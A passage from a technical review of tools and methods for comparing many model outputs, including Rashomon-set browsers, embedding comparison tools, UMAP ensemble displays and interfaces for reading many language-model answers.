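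Even spacing gives a good sense of the range but measures every distance from one reference output. Another output could be 0.30 from output 1 and still far from output 5, yet the rule would treat it and output 5 as interchangeable. With room for three outputs, both farthest first and even spacing would show topic, people and place.

#### Fixing the distance instead of the number

Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, choose representatives so that every output lies within a set distance of at least one of them. This distance limit determines how many representatives are needed. In the example, a limit of 0.10 requires three, one each for topic, people and place. At 0.30, output 5 alone is enough. A small limit may require more representatives than the screen can fit.

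Their framework, PRESTO, measures how much embeddings differ in shape. It first reduces each embedding to a few dimensions, for example with PCA. Then it uses persistent homology, a technique from topology that can be pictured as growing a ball around every point. It records the ball sizes at which clusters merge and at which loops and hollows appear and disappear. It turns this record into a set of curves and measures the distance between two embeddings' curves.

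Because the comparison uses only shape, it could be applied to Meier and Glinka's encoders, whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. In tests on image-generating models, Wayland and colleagues halved the number of configurations to examine while keeping each original configuration close to one of those retained. They also found that models with similar performance could have embeddings with quite different shapes, so a designer can't substitute quality scores for distances.

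PRESTO compares shape and ignores which item is where, which is a drawback for taxonomy work. If one embedding forms three round clusters by topic and another forms three clusters of the same shape by the people affected, PRESTO will treat them as the same, even though a user sorting questions would consider them completely different. A measure based on shared neighbours or pairs of items, such as the adjusted Rand index, is a better choice for this work.

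### Ranking maps by what people prefer

An interface could instead show the outputs that people are most likely to choose. *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality* (Morariu, Bibal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program can predict those choices. The study used 11 collections of images and seven projection methods, with several settings for t-SNE and UMAP. In each trial, a person saw eight maps of one collection, with small pictures in place of dots, and had 15 points to divide among the maps, with a limit of four per map. People could also mark maps as bad.

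The 54 participants, most of them familiar with projection methods, liked UMAP best overall, followed by t-SNE. On average, 18.5% of the judgements comparing two maps went against the majority. A model that used quality measures to rank the maps put a pair in the right order 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, it was right 78% of the time. Both accuracy figures are for image collections not used in training.

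These preferences depended more on layout than on accuracy. Removing every measure of how faithfully a map represents the data reduced the models' performance by only about two percentage points. Morariu and colleagues are confident that participants would have noticed misleading maps, because they could see which images the map had placed together. People can't make this check when the dots stand for citizens' questions, so ranking maps by preference could favour attractive ones with gaps that don't exist in the data.

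Preference ranking doesn't ensure variety either. Two nearly identical maps should get nearly identical scores, and Morariu and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates by hand before the study. They also describe a "metamap", on which each point stands for a whole map, and suggest picking the points farthest apart to get different views. But they draw the metamap with UMAP, which doesn't reliably preserve large distances. They also position the points by quality measures, and two maps can have the same quality scores but disagree about which items belong together. Farthest-first selection on the original distances between maps would avoid both problems.

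People in the study spent a median of 1.7 minutes on a set of eight maps when they found the task easy and 3.1 minutes when they found it hard, or roughly 13 to 23 seconds per map.

### Tools for browsing sets of good models

The most developed interfaces for Rashomon sets are for predictive models, where every model predicts the same thing and its accuracy can be measured. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. An earlier algorithm finds every sufficiently simple tree whose loss is within a chosen multiple of the lowest loss. For US data on whether defendants reoffend within two years, a multiple of 1.05 gave 1,365 trees.

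TimberTrek summarises the decision trees in a chart of concentric rings. The inner ring shows the first question in each tree, and the outer rings show the questions that follow. Wider segments stand for more trees. Users can click a segment to see only the trees that begin that way, open several trees side by side, and filter by accuracy, size or the information used. They can also save a tree with a note explaining why they chose it.

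In the main example, an imaginary data scientist sees that more than half of the trees start with prior crimes, and that no tree does without them. The data scientist then asks for trees that use neither age nor sex, and 33 remain. Anyone looking for such a tree would probably not find it in a small sample, since five trees chosen at random would include one of the 33 only about 12% of the time. (Leaving out age and sex doesn't guarantee fair predictions, because other variables may be related to them.)

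This example and a second one about car evaluations are hypothetical. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study, but they suggest that future researchers use the tool to find out how people choose between equally accurate models.

Additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable, offer similar choices. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes how equally accurate additive models can differ in how detailed their curves are, which variables they leave out and whether variables interact. It also explores fitting the choice of model to individual users. Rudin and colleagues also mention GAM Changer as a tool for exploring Rashomon sets. Its users edit the contributions in one model directly, instead of choosing from a list of models as in TimberTrek. An edit can take the model outside the Rashomon set, so the tool gives continuous feedback and lets users undo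 changes. *GAM Changer* (2021) lists an observational study with data scientists as ongoing work.

*VAR* (Iin, 2025) plots each model as a dot, with two measures as the axes and a third as the colour. One chart shows 152 models. A heatmap version also colours the space between the dots by interpolation, so a reader may see a promising region that contains no model. The charts showed that some trees with good scores on the training data did much worse on test data. A quality filter that uses only training loss would let those trees through.

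Five experts tried VAR after screening models with their usual numerical methods. They called it intuitive and flexible, and one reported saving considerable time, but the study didn't measure time or the quality of their choices. The most common concern was overlapping points. Some experts also wanted to compare several heatmaps at once, which VAR doesn't allow.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these tools, a dashboard for AutoML software, which trains many models automatically and usually recommends one. Users see how the number of models grows with the tolerance before setting it themselves. The dashboard then shows how often the models disagree, the range of predictions for each person and the variables that matter most to each model.

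Two of its measures are easy to confuse. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good model disagrees with the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the best model were replaced with one other good model. If three models each disagree with the best one about a different 5 of 100 people, ambiguity is 15% and discrepancy is 5%. An interface that reported only discrepancy would make the choice of model look less important than it is.

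Woźnica and colleagues tested the software on 28 datasets but not on users. Of the two AutoML systems they compared, H2O produced models that differed more from one another than AutoGluon's did, both in their predictions and in which variables mattered. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they limited H2O to 20 models and calculated variable importance differently for the two systems.

### Does the filter hide choices from the user?

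Rudin and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets remove an "interaction bottleneck". Normally, a user who spots a flaw in a model has to describe it to an analyst, who reformulates the problem and trains another model, which may have a new flaw. If the program has already found all the good models, the user can search them immediately. Rudin and colleagues write that even with hundreds of millions of models, "when they are organized effectively, humans can easily explore ...".

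The computational part of this argument is sound. Filtering a stored list is faster than training a new model for each request, and the 33 trees show that a useful model can be in the list without being the default. The evidence that people find the search easy is much weaker. Rudin and colleagues cite TimberTrek and GAM Changer, but the TimberTrek paper contains no user study, and Rudin co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

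The main objection is that the designer makes many choices before the user sees anything, including which models to train, how to measure quality, where to set the tolerance, what counts as a difference and how many outputs to show. In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.02 removes every alternative to topic, so the user could not know that grouping by place was possible. AutoML software narrows the set further by keeping only some of the models it tries. Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge that their sets are therefore incomplete.

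This objection weighs against presenting a handful of outputs as if they were the full range. It doesn't favour showing a single output instead, because that is a stricter filter with the same hidden choices. Letting users set the tolerance, as the AutoML dashboard does, addresses part of the problem. A taxonomy tool could also show how many outputs it considered and rejected, and let users choose whether "different" refers to the position of clusters or to which items are grouped together.

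Rudin and colleagues' claim is most plausible for people who can say what they want, such as a model that doesn't use age or sex. Searching the whole set serves them better than any selection of representatives. An official starting on 10,000 questions may not know what to search for until an example shows that the questions can be grouped by the people affected, so that official depends much more on the designer's selection.

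More freedom to choose also makes abuse easier. Woźnica and colleagues warn of "x-hacking", in which someone picks a model because its explanation suits them. Given several equally accurate models, a lender could choose the one that appears to reject people because of income instead of credit history. Outsiders may not be able to tell this from a legitimate choice based on expert knowledge. Stating the requirements before looking at the models would help distinguish the two, as would publishing how many models met them.

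## How can several embeddings be drawn so that people can compare them?

Picking three different outputs out of 448 helps only if the user can see how they differ. In 2011, Michael Gleicher and colleagues described three basic layouts for comparing charts. A designer can put the charts side by side, draw one on top of the other, or calculate and draw the difference. For rainfall in two cities, these would be two separate line charts, one chart with two lines, or a single line showing how much more rain fell in the first city. Gleicher has since advised readers not to get "too hung up on the precise definitions" in *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison*.

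*Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers that used these layouts, including 15 with quantitative user studies. Side-by-side charts were the most common layout, and more than half of the 245 examples compared only two charts.

Side-by-side maps leave each output intact, but the reader has to find the same item twice and remember one map while looking at the other. Overlaying the maps means the reader doesn't have to look back and forth, but two maps of the 10,559 Flemish questions would put 21,118 overlapping dots in one frame. Drawing only the differences works best for many charts, though readers can't interpret a difference without seeing the originals in some form. Designers therefore often combine layouts, for example by drawing lines between matching items on two maps. In user studies of bar charts and network diagrams, people did better when side-by-side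 charts also marked the differences.

L'Yi and colleagues treat animation as a separate layout. Animation helped people find the largest change between two bar charts, but experts who watched animated t-SNE maps said following the points was demanding.

Unlike the layout of a bar chart, the arrangement of items on a t-SNE or UMAP map can also change from run to run. Most tools for comparing embeddings therefore rely more on which items are near one another than on where each item is.

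### Counting shared neighbours

Neighbour overlap is the number or share of an item's nearest neighbours that are the same in two embeddings. The program finds the neighbours within each embedding separately, so the two embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions. In this invented example, two embeddings give the five nearest neighbours of a question about asthma in children:

| Rank | Embedding 1 | Embedding 2 |
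|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inhalers | Air pollution |
| 2 | Air pollution | Childhood vaccines |
| 3 | Hay fever | Inhalers |
| 4 | Lung cancer | School meals |
| 5 | Smoking | Playgrounds |

Inhalers and air pollution are on both lists, so the overlap is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Some tools instead report Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Here that is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Users therefore need to know which formula each tool uses before they can compare scores from different tools.

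The size of the dataset also affects how to interpret the overlap. If the second embedding's five neighbours were drawn at random from the other 10,558 questions, the lists would share 0.002 neighbours on average, so an overlap of two is far above chance. With only 50 questions in total, the average would be about 0.5.

The result also depends on how many neighbours the program counts. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) compared embeddings of words from English books of different periods in *Embedding Comparator*. With 12 neighbours, the word "que" was very similar in both embeddings because it belonged to a small set of French words. With 100 neighbours, the names of days and months stood out as stable.

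The overlap may be low even when the missing neighbours rank just below the cutoff. *embComp* (2019) presents another comparison tool, which detects this with a measure called spread. The tool takes an item's neighbours in one embedding and reports the worst rank that any of them has in the other. Suppose hay fever, lung cancer and smoking rank 6th, 7th and 9th in Embedding 2. The spread is 9, and the question's neighbourhood has barely changed. If smoking ranked 4,000th instead, the spread would be 4,000, but the overlap would still be 40%. The spread depends only on the most distant neighbour, so it works best alongside the overlap.

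Neither measure detects a tight cluster that moves as a block. If 200 questions about asthma stay together but move from near questions about lung disease to near questions about childhood, each one may keep the same 50 nearest neighbours. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) identified this problem and designed part of their tool, *Emblaze*, to deal with it.

### Why some experts avoid projections

Both 2022 papers began with interviews. Sivaraman and colleagues talked to nine experts, most of whom built or studied models of language, images or biological data. All nine had used projections such as t-SNE and UMAP, but many tended to avoid tools that rely on them.

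Some interviewees feared that a map could show false clusters. One expert in computational biology said that a map without clear clusters doesn't prove that the model is bad. Another found t-SNE useful mainly for embeddings that had already learned the expected structure. Otherwise, the expert said, it was "hard for me to pose different questions to it". Without labels to colour the points, the map may be just a "blob of points". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' limited expertise in projection may partly explain their doubts, since other tools can show where a map is distorted.

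Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people, including biologists and digital humanities scholars. Nine relied on projections, but several distrusted t-SNE because its maps depend so much on settings and chance. One had stopped using it, saying, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Another hesitated to use Procrustes alignment again because it was hard to tell whether the results came from the embeddings or the method.

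Eleven of the 13 people compared embeddings by looking up the nearest neighbours of selected items. This avoids the distortions of a map, but the user has to know which items to look up. They chose words or proteins they already knew about, or ones they expected to differ, and worried that they would miss surprises or appear to be cherry-picking.

These samples are small, and seven of the 13 came from the researchers' own professional network. The interviews explain why experts avoid projections but can't show how common this is.

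### Tools that lead users to changed items

The tools that followed calculate neighbour overlap for every item, so that users don't have to guess where to look.

*embComp* starts with an overview. For each neighbourhood size, a column of coloured cells shows how many items have each possible amount of overlap between their neighbours in the two embeddings. Clicking a cell highlights its items in the other views. In the paper's main example, the user compares two embeddings of 5,402 authors of visualization papers, made from records of who wrote papers together. The authors whose neighbours changed most had few publications and few co-authors. One method packed them close together, while the other scattered them among unrelated authors. The largest differences between embeddings may therefore involve the items with the least data.

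The Embedding Comparator ranks the items instead. It shows the items that are least similar across the two embeddings in one column and the most similar in another, each in a small panel called a domino. A domino contains two small maps of the item's neighbourhood, one per embedding, and lists of the shared and unshared neighbours. For example, the domino for "mean" shows that an embedding of books from the early 1800s places the word near others about conveying something, while one from the 1990s also places it near mathematical terms. The tool uses PCA by default because it gives the same map every time.

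Emblaze uses one large map and animates it from one embedding to the next. Lines called Star Trails join each item's old and new positions. A line's length shows how far the item moves, while its width and opacity show what share of the item's neighbours changed. An item that crosses the map along with all its neighbours gets a long but faint line. Users can also align the maps on a chosen group, which removes movement unrelated to that group.

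To help users find groups worth comparing, Emblaze looks for items that changed in the same way. For two items x and y, it calculates:

Distance = ½ × (Jaccard distance between neighbours gained + Jaccard distance between neighbours lost)

Jaccard distance is 1 minus Jaccard similarity. If x gains neighbours a, b and c, y gains b, c and d, and both lose the same neighbours, then x and y share two of the four gained neighbours. The distance for gains is 0.5, the distance for losses is 0, and the average is 0.25. The program clusters items by this distance and suggests the most interesting groups in the part of the map the user is viewing. For embeddings of news and Twitter posts, it suggested a group of words about drugs. On Twitter the group gained "weed" and "acid" as neighbours and lost more formal words such as "narcotic".

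*Parallel Embeddings* (Arendt, Nur and colleagues, 2020) links maps placed side by side. Its first design drew a line between each item's positions on neighbouring maps, but the crossing lines made it unreadable. The final version clusters the items on each map and bundles those that follow the same path from cluster to cluster. It draws links only for the groups a user selects. Because it clusters the two-dimensional UMAP positions, false clusters on a map can become groups in the display.

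*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) uses neighbour overlap to check a map against the data it was made from. Users first compare t-SNE maps made with different settings, then see where the chosen map keeps points near their original neighbours and how dense each area was in the original data. t-SNE can also draw clusters from random data, a problem that Chatzimparmpas and colleagues leave for future work.

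### What the evaluations measured

Boggust and colleagues tested the Embedding Comparator with 15 people who had worked with embeddings. Each person compared word embeddings from 1800–1810 and 1990–2000 once with the tool and once in a programming notebook, in random order. The notebook came with code for drawing maps and looking up neighbours, and people could also use any other software.

| Average per person | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
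|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about the causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. An insight was an observation that a word or type of word had a meaningfully similar or different place in the two embeddings, such as "aids" moving from words about help to words about the disease. The researchers counted insights from recordings and didn't check them against a list of correct answers, so the study shows that people found more insights, but not that they made fewer mistakes.

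Much of the advantage probably came from the ranking. Nine people using the notebook thought up words that might have changed and checked them one by one. One person wrote code for a measure much like the tool's, but it was too slow to run on more than 40 words. A plain ranked list might have helped these users nearly as much as the dominoes, but the study didn't test one.

Arendt and colleagues asked 24 computer science or data science students to compare two versions of a model's internal representations of dog photos. Half the students compared an early and a late stage of training, and the other half compared two layers of the network. The students answered questions that had correct answers, such as which breeds the model had learned to recognise better. Each student used both Parallel Embeddings and the Embedding Projector, a popular tool for viewing one embedding at a time, which they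 opened in two windows.

Students generally answered more accurately with Parallel Embeddings than with the Embedding Projector. The clearest difference was in recall, the share of the correct breeds they found, when they compared the two versions. They were also faster when comparing stages of training, but not significantly faster when comparing layers. This is better evidence that the answers were right, although the Embedding Projector wasn't designed for comparison and the tasks didn't test whether people noticed false clusters.

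The evidence for Emblaze is weaker. Three experts each used it to explore their own data for two to two and a half hours, without a second tool for comparison. One examined 1,500 patches from mammograms, projected five times by UMAP with different random starts. A long Star Trail drew attention to a patch labeled "lesion" that appeared among normal tissue on four of the five maps. After looking at the nearby images, the expert concluded that the label was probably wrong, an error that a single map would probably not have revealed.

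The same expert trusted groups that looked the same on all five maps. This is riskier, because only the random start varied, and UMAP can repeat the same false pattern on every run, as Nylund and colleagues' Gaussian cloud shows. The coloured stripes that summarised how much a group changed across the maps also confused all three experts at first.

The *embComp* paper assesses its tool through worked examples. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues did run a user study of t-viSNE and call its results promising.

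### Drawing hundreds of runs

These tools date from 2019 to 2022, and most were made to compare a few embeddings, often just two. More recent work also deals with many runs of the same projection. Like Parallel Embeddings, LayerFlow (2025) lines up maps and joins their clusters with flowing bands. According to Nylund and colleagues, the picture depends on the order of the maps, and the page width limits how many fit.

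*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* proposes five displays for larger ensembles. It illustrates them with 7,352 smartphone recordings of people's movements, projected 1,000 times with UMAP.

| Display | Reveals | Hides | With more items or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median map | A typical position for each item and how much it moves | Where the item moves, and whether clusters split or merge | Still one dot per item |
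| Small multiples | Changes in whole clusters | Movement of single items, and all the runs left out | More runs need more panels |
| Confidence ellipses | The range and direction of each item's movement | Whether an item has two separate landing places | More items mean more overlapping ellipses |
| Movement lines | How items move between runs | Typical positions and most individual items | Handles many lines by counting them per pixel |
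| Density contours | Areas where items often land | Which items land there | Handles many items and runs |

The **median map** looks like an ordinary scatterplot, with colour showing how far each point moves on average. It's the easiest of the five to read, but a cluster that splits in a third of the runs may look whole.

**Small multiples** are a grid of maps, one for each selected run. The program selects runs that are evenly spaced by Procrustes distance from a reference map. Readers can see that one run has three clusters and another has four, but following one of 7,352 dots from panel to panel is almost impossible. A reader might also fixate on the panel that fits a favourite theory, much as people fixated on single hurricane tracks.

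**Confidence ellipses** surround each point's average position. The inner ellipse covers one standard deviation and the outer ellipse covers three. Nylund and colleagues say these contain about 39.4% and 98.9% of the point's positions, assuming a normal distribution. If a point instead landed five units left of centre in half the runs and five units right in the other half, with a little vertical variation, the inner ellipse would contain almost none of its positions. With two ellipses per item, the smartphone data would need 14,704 ellipses, so the display is better for spotting unstable regions than for checking single items.

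**Movement lines** join each item's position in one run to its position in the next. The smartphone data produces about 7.3 million lines, so the program shades each pixel by how many lines cross it, using a logarithmic scale to keep rare movements visible. One weakness is that the lines depend on the order of the runs, which have no natural order. If an item is at A in two runs and at B in two others, the order A, A, B, B gives one line between A and B, but A, B, A, B gives three.

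**Density contours** pool the points from all runs, shade each area by how many points it contains, and outline the smallest areas that hold 50% and 95% of the total density. The shading is needed because a contour can surround an area with very few points. Because the display doesn't identify individual points, two clusters of the same shape could swap places in half the runs without changing the picture.

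A taxonomy tool could combine these displays, for example by showing the median map first and then opening a few small multiples when the user selects an unstable group. But Nylund and colleagues propose the displays without a user study, and leave it to future work to find out which ones help with which tasks.

### Does a median point come from a real run?

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can place a point at a position it has in none of the runs. Nylund and colleagues write that the median guarantees a position from at least one run, but they presumably took it separately for each coordinate, since they list the geometric median, which treats both coordinates together, as another option.

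Suppose three runs place an item at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The median of the horizontal positions (0, 1 and 2) is 1, and so is the median of the vertical positions (0, 2 and 1). The median map therefore puts the item at (1, 1), although no run put it there.

An even number of runs can cause the same problem in a single coordinate, because the median is then usually defined as the average of the two middle values. If an item lands at −5 in 500 runs and at 5 in the other 500, its median is 0, in the empty space the median was meant to avoid. Such an exact split is unlikely, and if 501 of the runs put the item at 5, the median would be 5. In practice, Nylund and colleagues found few meaningful differences between the mean, the median and two other ways of averaging.

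A program could draw each item at a position it actually had in one run, choosing the one with the smallest total distance to its positions in the other runs. In the example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) tie. If a second item landed almost exactly on the first in every run, tiny differences could put one at (1, 2) and the other at (2, 1), separating items that were together in all three runs. Coordinate medians avoid this, because if two items are within 0.1 of each other in both coordinates in every run, their medians are too.

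Another option is to show the single run that is closest to all the others. UMAP would then have produced every position and relationship on the map, but the map would also include features that arose by chance in that run. A median map is useful as a summary, as long as its caption doesn't describe it as a map that UMAP produced.

### Marking unstable points

A program can mark the points whose positions readers shouldn't rely on, instead of drawing all the variation. Jung, Fujiwara and Jo (2025), in *GhostUMAP2*, found that chance largely determines where UMAP puts some points. Their method gives points several duplicates, called ghosts, which start at slightly different places within a circle of radius r. A point counts as stable if all its ghosts end up within a distance d of it. Otherwise, its position depends heavily on chance.

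This takes much less work than comparing hundreds of full runs by eye. Jung and colleagues report that dropping ghosts that seem stable early on cuts the running time by up to 60% while still finding about 90% of the unstable points. They also built an interactive tool and demonstrated it on real datasets. The ghosts show only the variation caused by UMAP's own randomness, so a point can appear stable even if it belongs to a false cluster caused by chance patterns in the data.

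In a simple example, *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* (2025) combines two UMAP maps, one made with 10 neighbours per point and the other with 100, and uses circles and asterisks to mark points that fall into noticeably different clusters on the two. Readers can then see which points depend on the number of neighbours without checking each one on both original maps.

Neighbour overlap can also measure how stable a map is between runs. *ibUMAP* (2026) introduces a version of UMAP and compares it with the standard program. On 58 of 66 datasets, the new version's runs shared more of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. But the paper warns that agreement between runs doesn't show that a map is faithful to the data, and that the clusters found in a map can change even when the overall layout looks similar. A user who builds categories from those clusters should check them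 as well as the layout.

Points moving between maps isn't by itself evidence that a map is bad. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) describes a method that changes the data slightly by removing items, adding noise or duplicating outliers. It then projects each version and measures how well the resulting map keeps neighbours together. In the diagnostic maps, a point's colour shows how well its neighbourhood survives, and its size shows how much that varies.

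Readers can mistake movement between embedding maps for a lack of faithfulness to the data. When Hasan and colleagues repeatedly resampled one dataset, distances varied much more on UMAP maps than on t-SNE maps. But the two methods had similar average scores for trustworthiness, which measures whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. Colouring a median map by movement could therefore make UMAP look less faithful than t-SNE, even though the two were about equally faithful by this measure.

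A method can also score well even when its map changes visibly. t-SNE usually scored better than UMAP in these tests, but adding 2% noise to data on worm cells made the cells' paths of development harder to tell apart on the t-SNE map. Testing one type of change on these data took about 43 minutes on a fast laptop, so a tool would have to run the tests in advance. The threshold for calling a point too unstable also depends on what the map is for, so no single threshold works for every map.

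Hasan and colleagues evaluated their method through case studies. It is still unclear whether such markings make readers more careful or just give them another pattern to interpret. Researchers could test this by showing people maps of data with known clusters, with and without the markings, and counting the false clusters they accept and the real ones they reject.

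## How can a person compare many answers from a language model?

To compare many answers from a language model, someone has to decide what counts as a difference between them. For example, a user who asks a model 20 times to invent a historical figure gets 20 short biographies. A program can measure how far a point on a map moves between runs, but the biographies have no positions to measure.

### Sampling and temperature

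A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draws more or less random. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give the formula, where p is a token's original probability, t is the temperature and the sum covers the whole vocabulary:

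New probability = p^(1/t) / Σ p^(1/t)

Suppose only three words can follow "She was a" (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| pilot | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| baker | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Near zero, the program almost always picks the likeliest word. At very high temperatures, all words become about equally likely.

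More randomness doesn't always produce a wider range of good answers. In most sentences, grammar and meaning rule out nearly the whole vocabulary, but the model still gives the unsuitable tokens tiny probabilities, which a higher temperature increases. If the chance of an unsuitable token rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance that a 100-token answer contains at least one rises from about 10% to 63%. Verine and colleagues measure how much of the range of plausible text a model covers. In the simplified case they analyse, coverage commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls below its starting level.

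Users can't always change the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude 5 Sonnet ignore the setting. Users can still repeat a request to these models, but they can't turn the randomness up or down.

### What counts as a different answer?

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them PhD students, who use language models for open-ended tasks. One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and noticed that the plots could vary while the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. The researcher asked, "Is that similar?" The answer depends on whether the reader cares about plots or names.

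The interviewees all talked about the "distribution" or "diversity" of answers, but they had no shared way to measure either. Most looked at five to ten answers to get a general impression, usually in a programming notebook or a text file. One recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT, looking for rare behaviour. Another pointed out that a single answer from one model could also have come from a different model, so comparing one answer from each shows little about how the models differ.

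They also wanted different amounts of variation. Several were generating artificial data, such as film reviews, and near-identical reviews would have been a serious problem. Those building products for the public wanted the meaning or logic to stay the same, though the style could change.

Even the effect of temperature depends on which aspect of the answers a person compares. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that temperature had no systematic effect on style, though it can noticeably affect meaning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers became more diverse as temperature rose. It also found that answers were about as diverse when the model reasoned in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 as when it reasoned in English at 2.

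In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared the plots of stories written from the same prompt. In their test, a judge picks which of two stories has a narrative closer to that of a reference story. To test the effect of temperature, they used a program as the judge and three versions of OLMo, a small open model. When the reference came from the version trained only on example answers, the judge picked another story from that version 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1. Temperature had little effect on the results for the other two versions, which had further training on preferences or rewards.

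### Reading the answers themselves

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues built a tool for reading tens to hundreds of answers (*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, 2024). They first interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including doctors, company founders and artists. All eight inspected answers by hand because automatic scores hadn't been useful for their tasks. One founder had printed a thousand answers and read them all.

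The tool therefore keeps the full text on screen and marks relationships within it. It can lay the answers out in a grid, for example with one column per model. One feature highlights the longest passages that several answers share word for word. Another highlights the five most distinctive words in each answer. The third, Positional Diction Clustering, looks for sentences that do the same job in different answers, such as the opening line of a story. It works as follows:

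1. The program splits every answer into sentences and puts each sentence in its own group.
2. For each pair of sentences, it counts the words in each that also appear in the other, and divides the total by the combined length of the two sentences. This is their text similarity.
3. It goes through the pairs from most to least similar and gives each a score of 1.5 × text similarity + position similarity. Position similarity is high when the sentences come at about the same point in their answers.
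4. If the score is above 1.2, it merges the two sentences' groups, provided that at least 70% of the sentences in the new group come from different answers.
5. It orders the groups by their typical position in the answers. Sentences with no match stay alone.

For example, "The kitten lost her red ball" and "The puppy lost his red ball" each have six words and share four. Their text similarity is (4 + 4) / 12, or 0.67, which contributes 1.0 to the score. Suppose position similarity runs from 0 to 1. The sentences match if both open their stories, which raises the score to 2.0, but not if one opens a story and the other ends one, which leaves the score at 1.0.

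The weights Gero and colleagues chose for their study have side effects. Two sentences with no words in common can score at most 1.0, so "A favourite toy had vanished" would never match the kitten sentence directly. But two ten-word opening sentences that share only "the" and "a" score 1.3, which is enough to match. A single matching pair can also join two large groups, which may be why some groups grew so large that users couldn't see what the sentences in them had in common.

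Users can view the groups in two ways. The grid keeps each answer whole and gives matching sentences the same colour. The interleaved view lists matching sentences from different answers under one another and greys out words that repeat the line above. This makes small differences easy to see but removes each sentence from its context.

### Nine emails or fifty pieces of advice

Gero and colleagues had 24 graduate students use both the tool and a plain list that they could group by model or prompt. In the first task, the students picked one of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The time they took and their willingness to send the result did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. Some liked seeing all nine emails at once, but one called it "too much information".

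In the second task, students saw 25 pieces of advice from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and wrote down as many differences between the models as they could in ten minutes. They found significantly more differences with the new tool than with the list (p < 0.01). Most also found the tool easier and less overwhelming, although their workload ratings for the two interfaces did not differ.

The amount of text probably explains why the tool helped only in the second task. The prompts asked for answers of fewer than 100 words, so at 250 words a minute, nine emails take less than four minutes to read, while 50 pieces of advice could take 20. Students with the list had to skim and scroll, and many forgot what they had concluded about one model while reading the other.

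The result has some weaknesses. The researchers counted the differences students wrote down, but this count doesn't show whether the differences were real. Students worked longer with the tool (9.7 minutes against 8.8), and those who worked longer listed more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the tool kept people engaged, which would be a benefit in itself. The study compared the whole tool with the list, so it can't show how much Positional Diction Clustering contributed, though the grid version was the most used and best liked feature. One student stopped reading sentences in full after seeing similar ones in the same colour, which saves time but could cause a reader to miss an added "not".

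Eight case studies then looked at people's own work, in sessions of one to two hours. Six of them show where the tool helped and where it didn't:

| Field | Most answers viewed at once | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | 50 | Discovered that a prompt failed once in 50 answers |
| Academic writing | 20 | Picked the best version of each sentence from the interleaved view |
| Business | 50 | Found common themes among business ideas, then looked more closely within them |
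| History | 100 | Used the text without highlights to find unusual answers |
| Law | 20 | Compared adjectives that could matter in a trademark dispute, but needed to see sentences in context |
| Fiction and poetry | 40 | Got no highlights from Positional Diction Clustering because the texts varied too much |

The journalist planned to put the prompt into a web application, where one bad answer could break a later step. A handful of answers may not be enough to reveal such a failure. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, five answers will include a failure only about 10% of the time, and 50 answers about 64% of the time.

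Three people, including the journalist, were reluctant to view so many answers at first, but found new uses for them after the facilitator suggested it. The lawyer still thought ten was about right. The facilitator was one of the tool's designers, and participants came from the designers' professional networks, so the sessions are better evidence of how the tool could be used than of how many people would adopt it.

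### Merging answers into a graph

Reif and colleagues released GROVE in April 2026. Their interviewees found long blocks of answers overwhelming, so GROVE combines the answers into one diagram, with the full texts in a list beside it.

1. The program splits each answer into units. These are words by default, but users can choose phrases or whole sentences. (GROVE also calls these units tokens, though they differ from the model's own.)
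2. It turns each answer into a chain, with every word linked to the next.
3. It compares words across answers using embeddings and subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for each place by which their positions differ. For very common words such as "the", it compares the neighbouring words instead.
4. It merges two words if the result is above 0.5, unless this would create a loop.
5. It joins stretches without branches into single blocks and arranges everything from left to right. Words that occur in more answers appear larger.

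For example, two words with a similarity of 0.9 merge if they are four places apart (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) but not if they are 12 places apart (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3). Users can change the threshold, fade rare words or select a word to focus on the answers that contain it.

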